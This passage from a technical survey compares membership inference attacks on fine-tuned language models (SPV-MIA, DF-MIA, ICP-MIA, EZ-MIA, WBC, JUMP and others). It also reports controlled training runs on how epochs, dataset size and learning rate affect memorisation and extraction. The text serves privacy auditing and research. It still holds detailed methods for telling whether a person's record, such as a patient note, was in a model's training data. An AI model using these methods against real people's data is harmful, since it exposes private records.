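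Subtracting the base model's loss can make a membership test less accurate because a text's loss can't fall below zero, which leaves an easy text little room to improve. Suppose fine-tuning lowers an easy member's loss from 1.0 to 0.1 and a difficult non-member's from 4.0 to 2.8. The calibrated scores are 0.9 and 1.2, so the non-member is wrongly ranked as the more likely member. The plain loss test ranks them correctly because the target model has memorized the member almost completely.

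Results from a different set-up fit this explanation. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fully fine-tuned three models for two epochs on each of three datasets: patients' questions with doctors' answers (HealthCareMagic), medical instructions (MedInstruct) and news summaries (CNN-DM). Subtracting the base model's loss raised the plain loss test's AUC in the five cases where it was 0.851 or less, and slightly lowered it in the other four, where it was 0.885 or more.

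The effect could be much larger at a low FPR. Against a Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned on medical instructions, the plain loss test found 26.6% of members at a 1% FPR, while the calibrated test found only 7.8%. An auditor should therefore run both versions, since a weak calibrated result does not show that a heavily trained model is safe.

### Reference models trained on similar data

A model trained on the same subject but not on the record gives a better estimate of $\mu_{\text{out}}(x)$. LiRA uses many reference models, called shadow models, to measure the losses for each record both with and without that record in the training data, so the attacker no longer has to assume that $g$ and $\sigma$ are the same for every record.

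LiRA takes a lot of compute, and the attacker needs data that resembles the private records. Papers on language models often use the name for a much simpler comparison with one reference model. Some call this LiRA-Base when the reference is the base model, and LiRA-Candidate when the reference model is first fine-tuned on similar data.

Ran and colleagues compared reference models on AG News. They fine-tuned shadow models on another news dataset, TLDR News, and found that the base model was generally the better reference. For Min-K%++, their strongest attack in most tests, the other reference models gave a lower AUC than using no reference.

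Lu and colleagues got the opposite result when they fine-tuned the reference model on held-out records from the target's own dataset. This reference gave a higher AUC than the base model in all nine of their comparisons. On the doctors' answers, for example, the AUC against Llama 3.2 3B Instruct rose from 0.796 to 0.870.

The source of the reference model's training data probably explains this. A reference model trained on another news collection learns patterns specific to that collection, which can distort the comparison, while one trained on held-out records learns nearly the same general patterns as the target. The base model is therefore the sensible choice for most outsiders. A hospital auditing its own model can do better by setting aside some of its notes to train a reference model, and an insider with access to similar notes could train one on those.

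### SPV-MIA: a reference model trained on the target's own output

An attacker without similar records can prompt the target model to generate some. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes such an attack, SPV-MIA, which works as follows.

1. Take short openings from public texts on the same subject and let the target model continue them.
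2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the results. This is the reference model.
3. Make pairs of slightly altered versions of the text under test. One version replaces about a fifth of the tokens. The other replaces the same tokens with ones that differ in roughly the opposite way, according to the vectors the model uses to represent tokens.
4. Measure how far the original's probability stands above the average of the altered versions, under both models, and subtract the reference model's result from the target's.

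Written so that members score high, the signal for a model $M$ with $N$ pairs of altered texts is

$$v_M(x)=p_M(x)-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_M(x_i^{+})+p_M(x_i^{-})\right]$$

The idea is that memorization makes the exact wording of a text more probable than any nearby wording. Opposite changes matter because one change may make the text more probable just by making it more ordinary. The opposite change should then make it less probable, and the two effects roughly cancel.

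Fu and colleagues tested the attack on four models and three datasets, using LoRA for fine-tuning. On average, it had an AUC of 0.924 and found 46.9% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with about 0.70 and 10.5% for calibration with the base model. When they removed the trained reference model, the AUC fell to between 0.63 and 0.66. When they removed the altered texts instead, the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.92, so most of the attack's strength came from the reference model. About 1,000 generated texts worked nearly as well as 10,000, and using openings on unrelated subjects reduced performance by at most 3.6%.

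Ran and colleagues object that these target models were trained for 10 epochs, which makes them easy to attack and leaves the method's advantage unclear. But Fu and colleagues used early stopping, and the perplexities they report imply that loss per token differed by only 0.01 to 0.10 between training and test data. The plain loss test also did poorly against their models, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.63, whereas all the attacks did well against the badly overfitted models in LoRA-Leak.

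The objection still has some force, because the attack did much worse in shorter runs. Ilić and colleagues ran the attack's official code on models fine-tuned for 3 epochs. The attack found 4.9% of members at a 1% FPR against GPT-J (6 billion parameters) fine-tuned with LoRA on Wikipedia text, whereas Fu and colleagues had reported 55.4%. Other differences between the two set-ups may account for part of the drop.

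SPV-MIA still had a higher AUC than base-model calibration in six of nine cases in those shorter runs. On three of the datasets used by Chen and colleagues, however, dividing one model's loss by the other's gave a slightly higher AUC than SPV-MIA. SPV-MIA also has to process each text about 42 times, compared with twice for base-model calibration, so an attacker would probably try the base model first.

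### DF-MIA: a reference model trained on the texts under test

An attacker with a long list of suspected records already has text from the same source as the target model's training data, although some of it may be in the training set. *DF-MIA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the reference model on that list. If the reference model learns the non-members, its loss on them falls, and the target model's loss on them no longer looks unusually low by comparison.

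Training on the members in the list would hide the difference the attacker is looking for, so the method first uses a simpler attack, normally Neighborhood, to estimate which texts are non-members. It then expands the list from 2,000 texts to 30,000, copying the most likely non-members most often. Next, it changes some words in the half with the highest weights to reduce the effect of any members among them. Finally, it fine-tunes the base model on the resulting texts and uses the fine-tuned model as the reference model.

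Against a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters fine-tuned on AG News, DF-MIA raised the first attack's AUC from 0.754 to 0.879, and the share of members found at a 1% FPR from 2.1% to 9.8%. Calibration with the base model had an AUC of 0.786 and found 1.3% of members at the same FPR. Removing the weighted copying from DF-MIA lowered its AUC to 0.803. Removing the word changes instead lowered it only to 0.844 and barely changed the share of members found. Across three models and three datasets, the full method had the highest AUC each time and found between 5.8% and 26.9% of members at a 1% FPR.

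Lu and colleagues argue that using the test texts as reference data is a strong assumption and may bias the evaluation. The method doesn't suit someone who has a single letter and wants to know whether it was in a clinic's training set. Each text's score also depends on which other texts are tested with it. Someone screening thousands of candidate texts, though, already has them to use as reference data, and can run the attack without knowing which ones were in the training set.

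### When the base model is unknown or has already seen the records

The attacker usually knows the base model of a published LoRA adapter, but a chatbot's owner may not disclose which base model it uses. A wrong guess weakens the calibration, because two models can differ in which texts they predict poorly. Chen and colleagues report that their attack on short passages still beat the alternatives when the reference model was mismatched.

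Lu and colleagues trained a reference model on held-out records. It had 0.6 billion parameters, compared with about 3 billion in the targets, and came from a different model family, Qwen. Calibrating the attack with it still gave a higher AUC than using the true base model, so a reference model's training data can matter more than its architecture. If the reference and target models split text into tokens differently, the attacker can compare the probability of the whole text but not of each token.

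If the base model has already seen a record, the errors this causes depend on the attack and the record. For example, the plain loss test may wrongly flag a public text that was in the pretraining data but not in the fine-tuning set, because its loss may be low under the target model. Huang and colleagues recommend starting from the base model partly for this reason. Subtracting the base model's score removes most of the effect of the earlier memorization.

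If the text was in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, the same subtraction can hide its membership. The base model already predicts it well, so fine-tuning has little left to improve. This matters less for a model fine-tuned on hospital notes that were never public than for one fine-tuned on a mixture of a firm's private documents and web pages. It may also affect the benchmarks, since news and Wikipedia texts are common in pretraining data.

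### ICP-MIA: testing how much the model still has to learn

A different approach measures how much the model's loss on a text would fall with further training. Lu and colleagues first tested the idea with actual training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the doctors' answers, then trained it briefly on a mixture of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.368 on the non-members but only 0.125 on the members, which the model had already learned.

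An outsider with access only to an API can't run that extra training, so their attack, ICP-MIA, puts a helpful example in the prompt instead. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and an example $C$, the score is

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid C,x)$$

If the example makes the answer much more probable, the score is strongly negative, which suggests a non-member. If the example makes little difference, the model had probably already learned the answer. The attacker tries several examples and keeps the lowest score.

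One version of the attack uses similar questions and answers from a public dataset as examples. The other makes examples from the text under test, by hiding some of the answer's tokens or asking another language model to reword it. Hiding 30% to 70% of the tokens worked best. When fewer were hidden, the example gave away the answer for both members and non-members, and hiding more left the example unhelpful for either.

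The version that makes its own examples did better than base-model calibration on both measures in eight of nine comparisons. These are the shares of members found at a 1% FPR against Llama 3.2 3B Instruct:

| Attack | Doctors' answers | Medical instructions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 4.2% | 26.6% | 8.8% |
| Loss calibrated with the base model | 1.8% | 7.8% | 35.4% |
| SPV-MIA, with a reference trained on held-out records | 3.4% | 48.6% | 60.2% |
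| ICP-MIA, with examples made from the text | 17.2% | 32.6% | 51.8% |

SPV-MIA had an unusual advantage here because Lu and colleagues trained its reference model on held-out records rather than generated text. ICP-MIA beat SPV-MIA only on the doctors' answers.

These detection rates are uncertain, since each test had 500 non-members and a 1% FPR allows only five false positives. They also depend on which model writes the examples. Against the version of Llama 3.2 without instruction tuning, the attack found 10.8% of members on the medical instructions when Mixtral reworded the answers and 41.2% when GPT-4.1-mini did. The attack was weaker against Pythia, probably because Pythia makes less use of examples in its prompt. Against models fine-tuned with LoRA, it found about 6% to 9% of members.

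Lu and colleagues also checked whether the attack would misclassify pretraining text as fine-tuning data. They replaced some of the medical non-members with Wikipedia passages that Pythia had seen in pretraining, and the attack lost little accuracy. But the passages differed in subject from the fine-tuning data, which may have made them easier to recognize as non-members. A stronger test would use medical answers from the pretraining data.

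ICP-MIA normally needs the probability of each token in the answer. Lu and colleagues adapted it to APIs that return only text by estimating those probabilities from how close in meaning the model's tokens are to the true ones. The estimates require a second model, and Lu and colleagues used the base model. On the doctors' answers, this version had an AUC of 0.914, slightly below the 0.942 reached with the real probabilities.

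## Attack benchmarks: membership tests on single tokens and short passages

The calibrated score averages the change in log probability over a whole text, so a few words can decide the result. Chen and colleagues measured this change for each of about 10 million tokens from their educational texts. Fine-tuning made almost no difference to most tokens. But for 1.77% of the tokens in member texts, the change was more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 0.3% in a normal distribution. The largest drops in loss were on the shared vocabulary mentioned earlier.

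A rough calculation shows the harm this does. In their data, the loss fell by only 0.062 more per token on members than on non-members, which adds up to 6.2 over a text of 100 tokens. If a non-member contains one drug name that the model has learned from other patients' notes, and the loss on that name falls from 7.0 to 0.8, that drop of 6.2 cancels the whole difference.

Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that the target model predicted worse than the base model did. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves probability towards the dataset's common terms and away from other words. This loss is smaller for words in texts the model was trained on. The attacks below therefore ignore some tokens, limit how much any one token can count, or do both.

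### EZ-MIA: rises and falls at mispredicted tokens

EZ-MIA ("EZ" for error zone), an attack by Ilić and colleagues, keeps only the tokens where the target model's top guess is wrong. Training on a text leaves its clearest trace on those tokens, as the gradient argument predicts.

1. Run the text once through the target model and once through the base model.
2. Discard every token that the target model's top guess gets right.
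3. For each remaining token $t$, compute $\delta_t$, its log probability under the target model minus its log probability under the base model.
4. Add up the rises, add up the falls, and divide the first sum by the second.

If $E$ is the set of mispredicted tokens, the score is

$$\text{EZ}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in E}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in E}\max(-\delta_t,0)}$$

A text full of rare words tends to have large changes in both directions. Dividing one sum by the other makes such a text comparable to a more predictable one.

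Take an invented member, "rash after feeding neighbour's alpaca", and count each word as one token:

| Word | Base model | Target model | Change in log probability | Target's top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rash | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.69 | wrong |
| after | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.41 | right |
| feeding | 0.01 | 0.03 | +1.10 | wrong |
| neighbour's | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.29 | wrong |
| alpaca | 0.001 | 0.004 | +1.39 | wrong |

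EZ-MIA discards "after". Among the remaining tokens, the rises total 3.18 and the only fall is 0.29, so the score, which is their ratio, is about 11. The ordinary calibrated score, the average of all five changes, is 0.66.

The note "metformin stopped before sailing trip" is a non-member. The target model was trained on many other notes that mention metformin, so the word's probability rises from 0.002 to 0.60, a log-probability change of +5.70. The other four changes are −0.22, +0.41, −0.69 and +0.41. The calibrated score is 1.12, which wrongly ranks this note above the member. EZ-MIA discards "metformin" and "trip" because the target model predicts them correctly. The remaining rise is 0.41 and the falls add up to 0.92, for a score of 0.44.

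This protection can fail when a word becomes more likely but is still not the model's top prediction. If "metformin" had risen only to a probability of 0.20, with another word still more likely, its log-probability increase of 4.61 would have counted toward the score, which would have been about 5.5.

Ilić and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each of three sources: Wikipedia (WikiText), short news items (AG News) and longer news articles (XSum). They trained for up to 3 epochs and kept the best-validation checkpoint. GPT-2 had full fine-tuning and the two larger models had LoRA, so the table can't show the effect of model size. Each cell gives the AUC and then the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR):

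| Text | Target model | Calibration with the base model | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | GPT-2 | 0.810 / 5.2% | 0.899 / 17.5% | 0.984 / 66.3% |
| WikiText | GPT-J | 0.615 / 2.7% | 0.763 / 4.9% | 0.781 / 10.7% |
| WikiText | Llama-2 | 0.623 / 2.5% | 0.780 / 5.4% | 0.771 / 9.4% |
| AG News | GPT-2 | 0.773 / 2.0% | 0.879 / 18.1% | 0.950 / 39.4% |
| AG News | GPT-J | 0.828 / 3.1% | 0.915 / 21.6% | 0.955 / 42.6% |
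| AG News | Llama-2 | 0.844 / 3.8% | 0.898 / 15.8% | 0.961 / 46.7% |
| XSum | GPT-2 | 0.961 / 14.7% | 0.927 / 31.4% | 0.993 / 82.6% |
| XSum | GPT-J | 0.787 / 6.2% | 0.761 / 5.6% | 0.860 / 19.7% |
| XSum | Llama-2 | 0.799 / 5.5% | 0.756 / 5.3% | 0.840 / 17.6% |

SPV-MIA had a higher AUC than EZ-MIA only for Llama-2 on WikiText, and even there EZ-MIA found more members at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). At a 0.1% FPR, EZ-MIA found 10.1% of members on average, compared with 1.8% for SPV-MIA. EZ-MIA also takes much less compute, since it needs only two model runs per text and no training.

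The choice of tokens seems to matter more than the ratio. In a smaller test on GPT-2 XL, the score had an AUC of 0.895 on mispredicted tokens and 0.797 on correctly predicted ones. The share of mispredicted tokens that rose gave 0.904, and their average change gave 0.877. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the gap between 0.895 and 0.904 is too small to show which formula is better.

On Enron emails, EZ-MIA had AUCs of 0.721 to 0.886 against four models, but at a 1% FPR it found only 1.7% to 3.4% of members, hardly more than the plain loss test. This may be because some non-members quote training emails. These would get very high scores, and a few of them are enough to greatly reduce the share of members found at a low FPR. Ilić and colleagues did not test this explanation.

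Text length also causes errors. On XSum articles left at their natural length, the members that the attack missed averaged 430 tokens, compared with 354 for all members. On these missed members, the target model did worse at mispredicted tokens than the base model, despite having trained on the texts. The non-members that the attack wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A short text has few mispredicted tokens, so a handful of large rises can produce a high score. An auditor should therefore set the threshold using non-members of similar length.

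### HT-MIA: counting improvements on hard tokens

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) proposes HT-MIA ("HT" for hard tokens), a close relative of EZ-MIA. It selects a fixed share of the text's tokens, those with the lowest probabilities under the target model, and computes the fraction of them that are more probable under the target model than under the base model. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.2, so no single token can dominate the score.

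In one pair of clinical notes, 91% of the hard tokens had risen in the member and 70% in the non-member. A high fraction is therefore normal even for unseen notes, so the attacker needs known non-members to choose a sensible threshold.

The attack had the highest AUC on two sets of clinical-style notes and on Wikipedia. Against Qwen3 0.6B fine-tuned on one of the clinical sets, it found 38.4% of members at a 1% FPR, while a test that compares the two models' probabilities for the whole text found 28.4%. It was weak against GPT-2 on the other clinical set, where it had an AUC of 0.568 and found 1.8% of members.

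On IMDB film reviews, the whole-text comparison scored higher than HT-MIA, with AUCs of 0.959 and 0.974 against 0.923 and 0.947. Jawad and colleagues attribute this to short, formulaic reviews whose token probabilities rise fairly evenly. HT-MIA discards most of the tokens, so it loses evidence when the change is spread over the whole text.

### WBC: votes from short passages

Chen and colleagues keep every token but limit its influence. Their attack, WBC (window-based comparison), slides a window of $w$ consecutive tokens along the text and adds up each model's losses inside it. The window votes "member" if the target model's total is lower than the base model's. For a text of $n$ tokens, the score for one window size is the share of windows that vote "member":

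$$T_w=\frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{base}}>\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\ell_j^{\text{target}}\right]$$

With two-word windows, all four windows in the alpaca note produce "member" votes, but only two of the four in the metformin note do. A rise in the probability of "metformin", however large, can change only the votes of the windows that contain it.

A vote from a single token is little better than chance. Adding tokens makes each vote more reliable until the window is long enough to include a domain term that decides the vote by itself. On the Khan Academy texts, the AUC was highest with four-token windows, at 0.834, and fell to 0.702 with 32-token windows. The best size varies between datasets, so WBC averages the scores from ten sizes between 2 and 40 tokens, most of them small. Averaging raised the AUC only to 0.837 but identified more members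 at a 1% FPR.

WBC counts the sign of each window's difference as a vote. When Chen and colleagues used the size of the difference instead, the AUC dropped to 0.705, almost the same as comparing the two models' average losses. They also found that extreme changes were scattered through the text almost at random. Because a short window also helps by averaging out noise in scattered tokens, WBC's success is not evidence that models memorize whole phrases.

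Chen and colleagues tested WBC mainly on Pythia 2.8B with eleven datasets, six written by another language model and five containing news, reviews, Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts. They reported that WBC had a mean AUC of 0.839 and found 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.754 and 5.2% for the strongest of thirteen other attacks. Averaging their results for the individual datasets gives 0.844 and 13.0% for WBC, and 0.749 and 5.9% for SPV-MIA. By these averages, WBC found a little over twice as many members, while the reported figures imply nearly three times as many.

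On WikiText, WBC had by far the highest AUC, 0.784, but found only 2.8% of members at a 1% FPR. A classifier that combined several loss measures found 3.5%. WBC also does worse on short texts, because they provide few windows. When Chen and colleagues cut the Khan Academy texts from 512 tokens to 64, its AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.606.

WBC also needs a suitable reference model. It usually beat the average-loss comparison even with a mismatched one, but when the reference for Pythia was GPT-J, a model from another family, WBC had an AUC of 0.673 and the average-loss comparison had 0.685. Differences between the target and reference models can flip the vote in a short window, but they partly cancel over a whole text.

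### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. An attacker can choose which tokens to hide and get probabilities for all of them in one run.

A text's score depends heavily on which tokens are hidden. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first study of such attacks, scored each text with 100 random choices of hidden tokens. A text's score varied across these choices with a standard deviation of about 0.10, while members and non-members differed by only about 0.06 on average. The paper's attack, SAMA, therefore hides more tokens at each of several steps. At each step it draws many small groups of hidden tokens, usually ten tokens per group, and each group counts as one vote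 on whether the target model does better than the base model. Votes from steps with fewer hidden tokens count for more.

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) chooses the tokens more carefully. Jun and No first hid one token at a time in Wikipedia texts and found that members and non-members differed most at tokens the base model considered unlikely. JUMP uses a small add-on to the base model to find 64 such tokens, hides them all at once, and compares how well the two models restore them. Before averaging, it caps each token's change in probability at a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which limits the effect of domain terms much as voting does.

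The membership inference attacks JUMP and SAMA were compared on two open models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 documents from each of six sources. JUMP had a mean AUC of 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream, compared with 0.819 and 0.851 for SAMA. At a 1% false positive rate on LLaDA, JUMP found 46.6% of members and SAMA found 26.3%. JUMP needed three model runs per text, while SAMA needed 32. The plain loss test had a mean AUC of 0.527 on LLaDA, so an owner who relied on it would have missed nearly all of this leakage.

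Most of JUMP's accuracy depends on having the exact base checkpoint as a reference. Without a reference model, Jun and No compare the probability of each hidden token with the probabilities of the model's own alternatives, and the mean AUC falls to 0.609 on LLaDA and 0.638 on Dream. Using other versions of LLaDA as the reference gave AUCs of 0.605 to 0.695. WBC also depends on its reference model, and without one its AUC on the Khan Academy texts is 0.569.

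JUMP's AUC on LLaDA was also close to chance after one epoch, at 0.526, but rose to 0.732 after two. The main results come from models trained for three or four epochs on very small datasets, so they provide little evidence about a single pass over a large one.

Jun and No's checkpoint selection was flawed because they kept the saved model with the lowest loss on the same texts that later served as non-members. For LLaDA, this selected an earlier checkpoint on two of the six sources, GitHub and Hacker News. When they continued both runs to four epochs, JUMP's AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91 on GitHub and from 0.76 to 0.86 on Hacker News, so the flaw had not inflated the results.

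### Comparing scores between papers

These benchmarks split public text at random, so their measurements of leakage avoid the bias of the date-based tests described earlier. Chen and colleagues checked their splits with a classifier that used only the words in each text, and its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51 on all eleven datasets.

However, a clean measurement applies only to the models in that benchmark. Calibration with the base model had an AUC of 0.810 on WikiText when Ilić and colleagues tested GPT-2, but only 0.591 when Chen and colleagues tested Pythia. Both groups used the same simple attack on text from the same source, yet their results differ by more than most attacks differ from each other.

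The AUCs of EZ-MIA (0.984) and WBC (0.505) against GPT-2 cannot be used to rank the two attacks, because they were measured on different texts. EZ-MIA's figure is for WikiText, where even the plain loss test reached 0.725. WBC's is for Khan Academy texts, where the average-loss comparison also did no better than guessing. Ilić and colleagues also tested EZ-MIA on shorter texts, in blocks of exactly 128 tokens that can join parts of several articles, while Chen and colleagues tested WBC on texts of at least 512 tokens. EZ-MIA might do worse on the longer texts, and WBC would probably do worse on the shorter ones.

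The EZ-MIA and WBC teams did not test each other's attacks, and Jawad and colleagues tested neither. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers, because every attack is tested on the same fine-tuned models, but they still depend on how well the researchers set up the competing attacks. Both teams have published their code, so an auditor can run EZ-MIA and WBC on the same model and held-out records, with little computation beyond the two model runs per text that both attacks share.

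## Controlled training runs: epochs, dataset size and learning rate

Training runs that change one factor at a time are needed to show whether the choice of model, text length or training settings makes a target model easier to attack. Comparing benchmarks that differ in all three can't separate their effects.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues carried out such runs in their TRAP study. They used full fine-tuning on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three kinds of data:

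- 3,268 student essays with names, email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The curators of the essays had replaced the original details with made-up ones of the same type. The models trained on every word.
- Up to 2,198 synthetic job applications. The model read an applicant's file and learned to fill in the email address, phone number and postal address, all of which it could copy from the file.
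- Up to 2,000 published clinical cases, each with an invented patient ID. The model read the case and learned to give the diagnosis.

To test memory, the model was given only the applicant's name and application ID, or only the patient ID, without the file. The essays were cut so that the model could not copy a detail from an earlier mention.

They trained one model on each half of the split described earlier and scored only the sensitive detail. The first score is the detail's probability, and the second adjusts that probability for the spread of the model's predictions. The third is the detail's rank among up to 63 decoys of the same type. The fourth is the detail's log probability minus its log probability under the model trained on the other half. An outsider could not compute this fourth score. They report a normalized AUC, which is twice the distance between the AUC and 0.5, so 0 is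 guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Training time

Memorization kept rising after the epoch with the lowest validation loss and levelled off at about ten times that number of epochs. For example, if a model's validation loss was lowest at epoch 3, its memorization would rise until about epoch 30.

The clearest comparison uses 35 versions of the task with portal numbers, which varied the difficulty of the unstated rule and the number of applicants. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained each version once to its best-validation checkpoint and once for longer. These are the averages:

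| Measure | Best-validation checkpoint | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the secret, compared with the model trained on the other half | 2.6 times | 111.6 times |
| Secrets ranked first among the decoys | 8.0% | 27.1% |
| AUC of the probability score on the secret | 0.730 | 0.878 |
| AUC of the probability score on the whole text | 0.452 | 0.649 |

Early stopping removed much of the leakage but not all of it. The last two rows show that an auditor can easily miss the rest by testing only the whole text. At the best-validation checkpoint, that test did worse than guessing, while the same test on the secret alone had an AUC of 0.730.

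Extraction began later in training than detection. In another set of runs with 1,000 applicants, models given the name and application ID reproduced exact portal numbers only when training continued past the best-validation checkpoint. Under one of the hard rules, two of the three models eventually reproduced the numbers for 15% to 20% of applicants.

The choice of checkpoint can depend on tiny differences in validation loss. In two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model on the essays, the validation losses after the first and second epochs differed by less than 0.02, but leakage differed by about a factor of two. A developer who has two checkpoints with nearly equal validation losses should probably keep the earlier one.

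One epoch of fine-tuning can be enough for an attack to identify many training examples. Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on news articles (XSum) and ran EZ-MIA after each epoch on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 54.1% of members after one epoch and 90.2% after three. The AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.957, and the generalization gap also grew. In the diffusion-model tests, by contrast, JUMP was close to chance on LLaDA after one epoch. Leakage also depends on the model, the data and the learning rate, which affect how much a model learns from each epoch.

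### Dataset size

For all three kinds of data, models memorized more about each record when trained on fewer records. The effect was largest after long training. With 20 applicants, the target model assigned the secret about 5,500 times the probability that the other model did. With 2,198 applicants, the ratio was 2.7.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mostly ruled out one possible explanation, that models see each record more often on a small dataset because validation loss takes more epochs to reach its lowest point. Under the hardest rule, the best-validation checkpoint came after 20 epochs with 20 applicants, 30 with 100, and 16 with 2,198, with no clear trend. Small datasets did not lead to longer training on the essays either. In the clinical cases, however, one model trained for 8 epochs on the smallest set and 1 on the largest, so extra passes may explain part of the effect there.

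Ilić and colleagues tested larger datasets. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Wikipedia text for up to three epochs and measured these AUCs:

| Members | Plain loss | Calibration with the base model | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 |

Each record's share of the updates fell by a factor of 25 from the first row to the last, while the number of passes over it stayed about the same. All three attacks became weaker, as expected from the share-of-updates argument. But EZ-MIA still did better with 250,000 members than base-model calibration did with 10,000. An audit that uses a weak attack could therefore make a modest dataset look safer than a much larger one tested with a stronger attack.

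Ustaomeroglu and colleagues advise developers to pool as much data as possible. Pooling lowers the risk to each record but adds more people's records to the training set, so the total number of people an attacker can identify may still rise.

### Learning rate

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0005 and stopped each run at its best-validation checkpoint. Memorization increased with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series. Between the lowest and highest rates, the normalized AUC of the probability score rose from about 0.3 to 0.8 on the clinical cases and from near zero to about 0.5 on the essays.

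Models trained at higher learning rates did not train for more epochs. On the essays, the smallest model memorized least at the lowest rate, even though it needed nine or ten epochs at that rate and three to five at the higher ones. But larger steps move the weights further in each epoch, so it is fairer to compare runs that have reached the same training loss.

In that comparison, the amount of extra memorization depended on the score used to measure it. On 200 clinical cases, once training loss was close to zero in every run, the normalized AUC of the probability score differed by 0.3 to 0.4 between the lowest and highest learning rates. The gap was about 0.1 or less when the score compared the model with one trained at the same rate on the other half of the data. A higher rate makes a model more confident about everything it trained on, and comparing it with the matched model cancels much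 of that confidence. An outsider doesn't have the matched model, so the probability score is closer to what they could exploit.

They also trained on one example at a time, whereas their normal recipe for the clinical cases averages 16 cases in each step. For the clinical cases, one pass of this training led to as much memorization as 70 epochs of the normal recipe at the same learning rate. This supports the idea that the size of the update from each example matters, and it suggests that batch size matters too. But the result did not hold for the essays, where a single pass led to less memorization than the normal recipe. Each essay is a long text with only a few sensitive words, so one step may teach the model little about them.

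In these runs, a low learning rate had few drawbacks apart from requiring more epochs. Loss on unseen records rose slightly as the rate increased to 0.0002 and sharply at 0.0005. These results support using the lowest rate that reaches the performance needed.

### Rare secrets in an easy dataset

Real datasets often mix many routine records with a few unusual ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built an extreme example from 2,000 job applications. In 99% of them, the model had to copy details from the file. In the other 20, it had to give the applicant's "favorite number", a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file, so the model could answer only by memorizing it. For comparison, they also trained models on the 20 unusual applications alone.

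When trained on the secrets alone, the model reached its best-validation checkpoint after one epoch. The numbers followed no pattern, so further training could only make the model more confident about wrong numbers for unseen applicants. On the mixed dataset, validation loss kept falling for about ten epochs because the model was still getting better at copying, and it trained on the 20 secrets again in each of those epochs.

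A simple example shows why the share matters. Suppose another epoch lowers the validation loss on ordinary applications by 0.05 and raises it on favorite numbers by 2.0. If the validation set has the same mixture as the training set, the overall change is

$$0.99\times(-0.05)+0.01\times 2.0\approx-0.03$$

The average improves, so training continues. If favorite numbers made up 10% of the data, the change would be

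$$0.90\times(-0.05)+0.10\times 2.0\approx+0.16$$

Early stopping would then end the run. The experimental results were consistent with this reasoning, since at a share of 5% to 10%, the model memorized the secrets about as strongly in the mixture as it did alone.

At 1%, the difference was large. For the model with 70 million parameters, the target model's probability for a secret, relative to that of the model trained on the other half, was 66 times as high after training on the mixture as after training on the secrets alone. For the model with 160 million parameters, it was 15 times as high. Exact extraction was also more frequent with the mixture, by a factor of seven for the smaller model and two for the larger one.

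These factors are rough, because three repeats with the smallest model gave probability ratios of 99, 2,459 and 8,671. If the other model treats all 10,000 possible numbers as equally likely, those ratios mean about a 1%, 25% and 87% chance of generating the right number in one attempt.

The other applications, which were the easy majority, affected extraction but made no visible difference to membership inference. With so few secrets, membership tests were nearly perfect whether or not those applications were present.

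A second experiment supports the explanation. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added 20 clinical cases to 2,000 job applications, training lasted 24 epochs, and the model gave the diagnoses 4,417 times the probability the other model did. When they trained on the same 20 cases alone, the ratio was 5.1. When they replaced the job applications with a task the model could not learn, training stopped after three or four epochs and the ratio was close to 1. They ran each test only once, but the differences are very large.

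However, more epochs did not always lead to more memorization. A run with a low learning rate lasted 129 epochs on the same mixture and stayed at chance. The effect also disappeared with Pythia 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which learned the easy majority within one or two epochs and therefore stopped early. It may return in a large model if the majority task takes many epochs to learn, but these experiments did not test that.

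### Why a good validation curve is no evidence of privacy

Validation loss may not reveal memorization because it is averaged over records the model did not train on. A model can memorize one patient's phone number without any change in its loss on other patients' notes. Even if memorization makes the model worse at predicting other phone numbers, those digits are a tiny part of the validation text, so improvements elsewhere can offset the increase in loss.

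The student essays are a common case of this problem. Their ordinary wording determines when training stops, and by then the model has already begun to memorize the personal details. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the sensitive details directly against similar details from held-out records, using more than one score, and running the same test on the base model to see the results before any fine-tuning.

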